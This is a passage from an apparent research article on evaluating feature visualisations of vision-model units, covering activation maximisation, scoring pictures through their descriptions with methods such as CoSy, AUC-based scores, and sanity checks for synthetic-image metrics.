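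Feature visualisation helped the researchers diagnose these problems. Activation maximisation on an ordinary probe's "car" vector produced vegetation and stretches of road, which became much less prominent after the researchers subtracted the component that the vector shared with the second probe's. Vectors trained on outlines also produced images with less background, which agrees with their better hard accuracy and segmentation scores. However, heat maps showed that the "building" vector often relied on the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps to detect sky, and this was not apparent in the synthetic images.

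### Scoring a picture through its description

The simplest way to apply these tests to a feature visualisation is to have a person or a model describe the picture and then score the description. The score would depend on the describer as well as the picture. A viewer of the ordinary picture of unit 143 in GoogLeNet might write "tops of dogs' heads", although the unit seems to respond to fur. CoSy would generate images of dogs' heads, whose fur would probably activate the unit, so the mistaken description would score well. Another viewer might describe an informative picture as "brown swirls", which would score badly.

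A researcher could estimate this error by using the same describer on other images. Descriptions of the photographs that most activate the unit would show whether the synthetic image is more or less informative than natural exemplars. Descriptions of another unit's picture would give a baseline for how well the describer and image generator do without relevant information. For output units, the researcher could also check the words against the class label before generating any images. If the true labels have an AUC of 0.98 but the describer names the right class only 60% of the time, most of the error comes from the picture or the describer rather than the generator.

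Describing images in words likely loses some information. GPT-5.6-Terra predicted activations better from photographs than from its own descriptions of them, and synthetic images are probably harder to describe.

A researcher can also obtain the list c directly from the visualisation, without putting it into words. She could show people the visualisation and a random sample of photographs, ask them how strongly each photograph should activate the unit, and correlate their answers with the real activations. This needs no image generator, and correlation passes both sanity checks. However, strong activations are rare. If 0.5% of photographs strongly activate a unit, a sample of 1,000 contains about five that do. The researcher could add photographs that strongly activate the unit, but she would have to give each one less weight in the calculation, or the score would again behave like recall.

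The photograph task avoids this problem by comparing extremes, but it has a related weakness. A viewer who mistakes a dog unit for an animal unit will still choose correctly whenever the other photograph shows no animal. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a 2023 version of the task, by Zimmermann and colleagues, similar to the form of AUC that fails the Extra Labels Test.

The sanity checks could work for pictures with little change. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, a researcher could start with a set of synthetic images that shows all three, then either remove the foxes and cars or add images made for an unrelated unit. A sound score should fall in both cases. Neither check requires anyone to describe a picture, and both could be used to test FID, CLIP accuracy or any other score for synthetic images.
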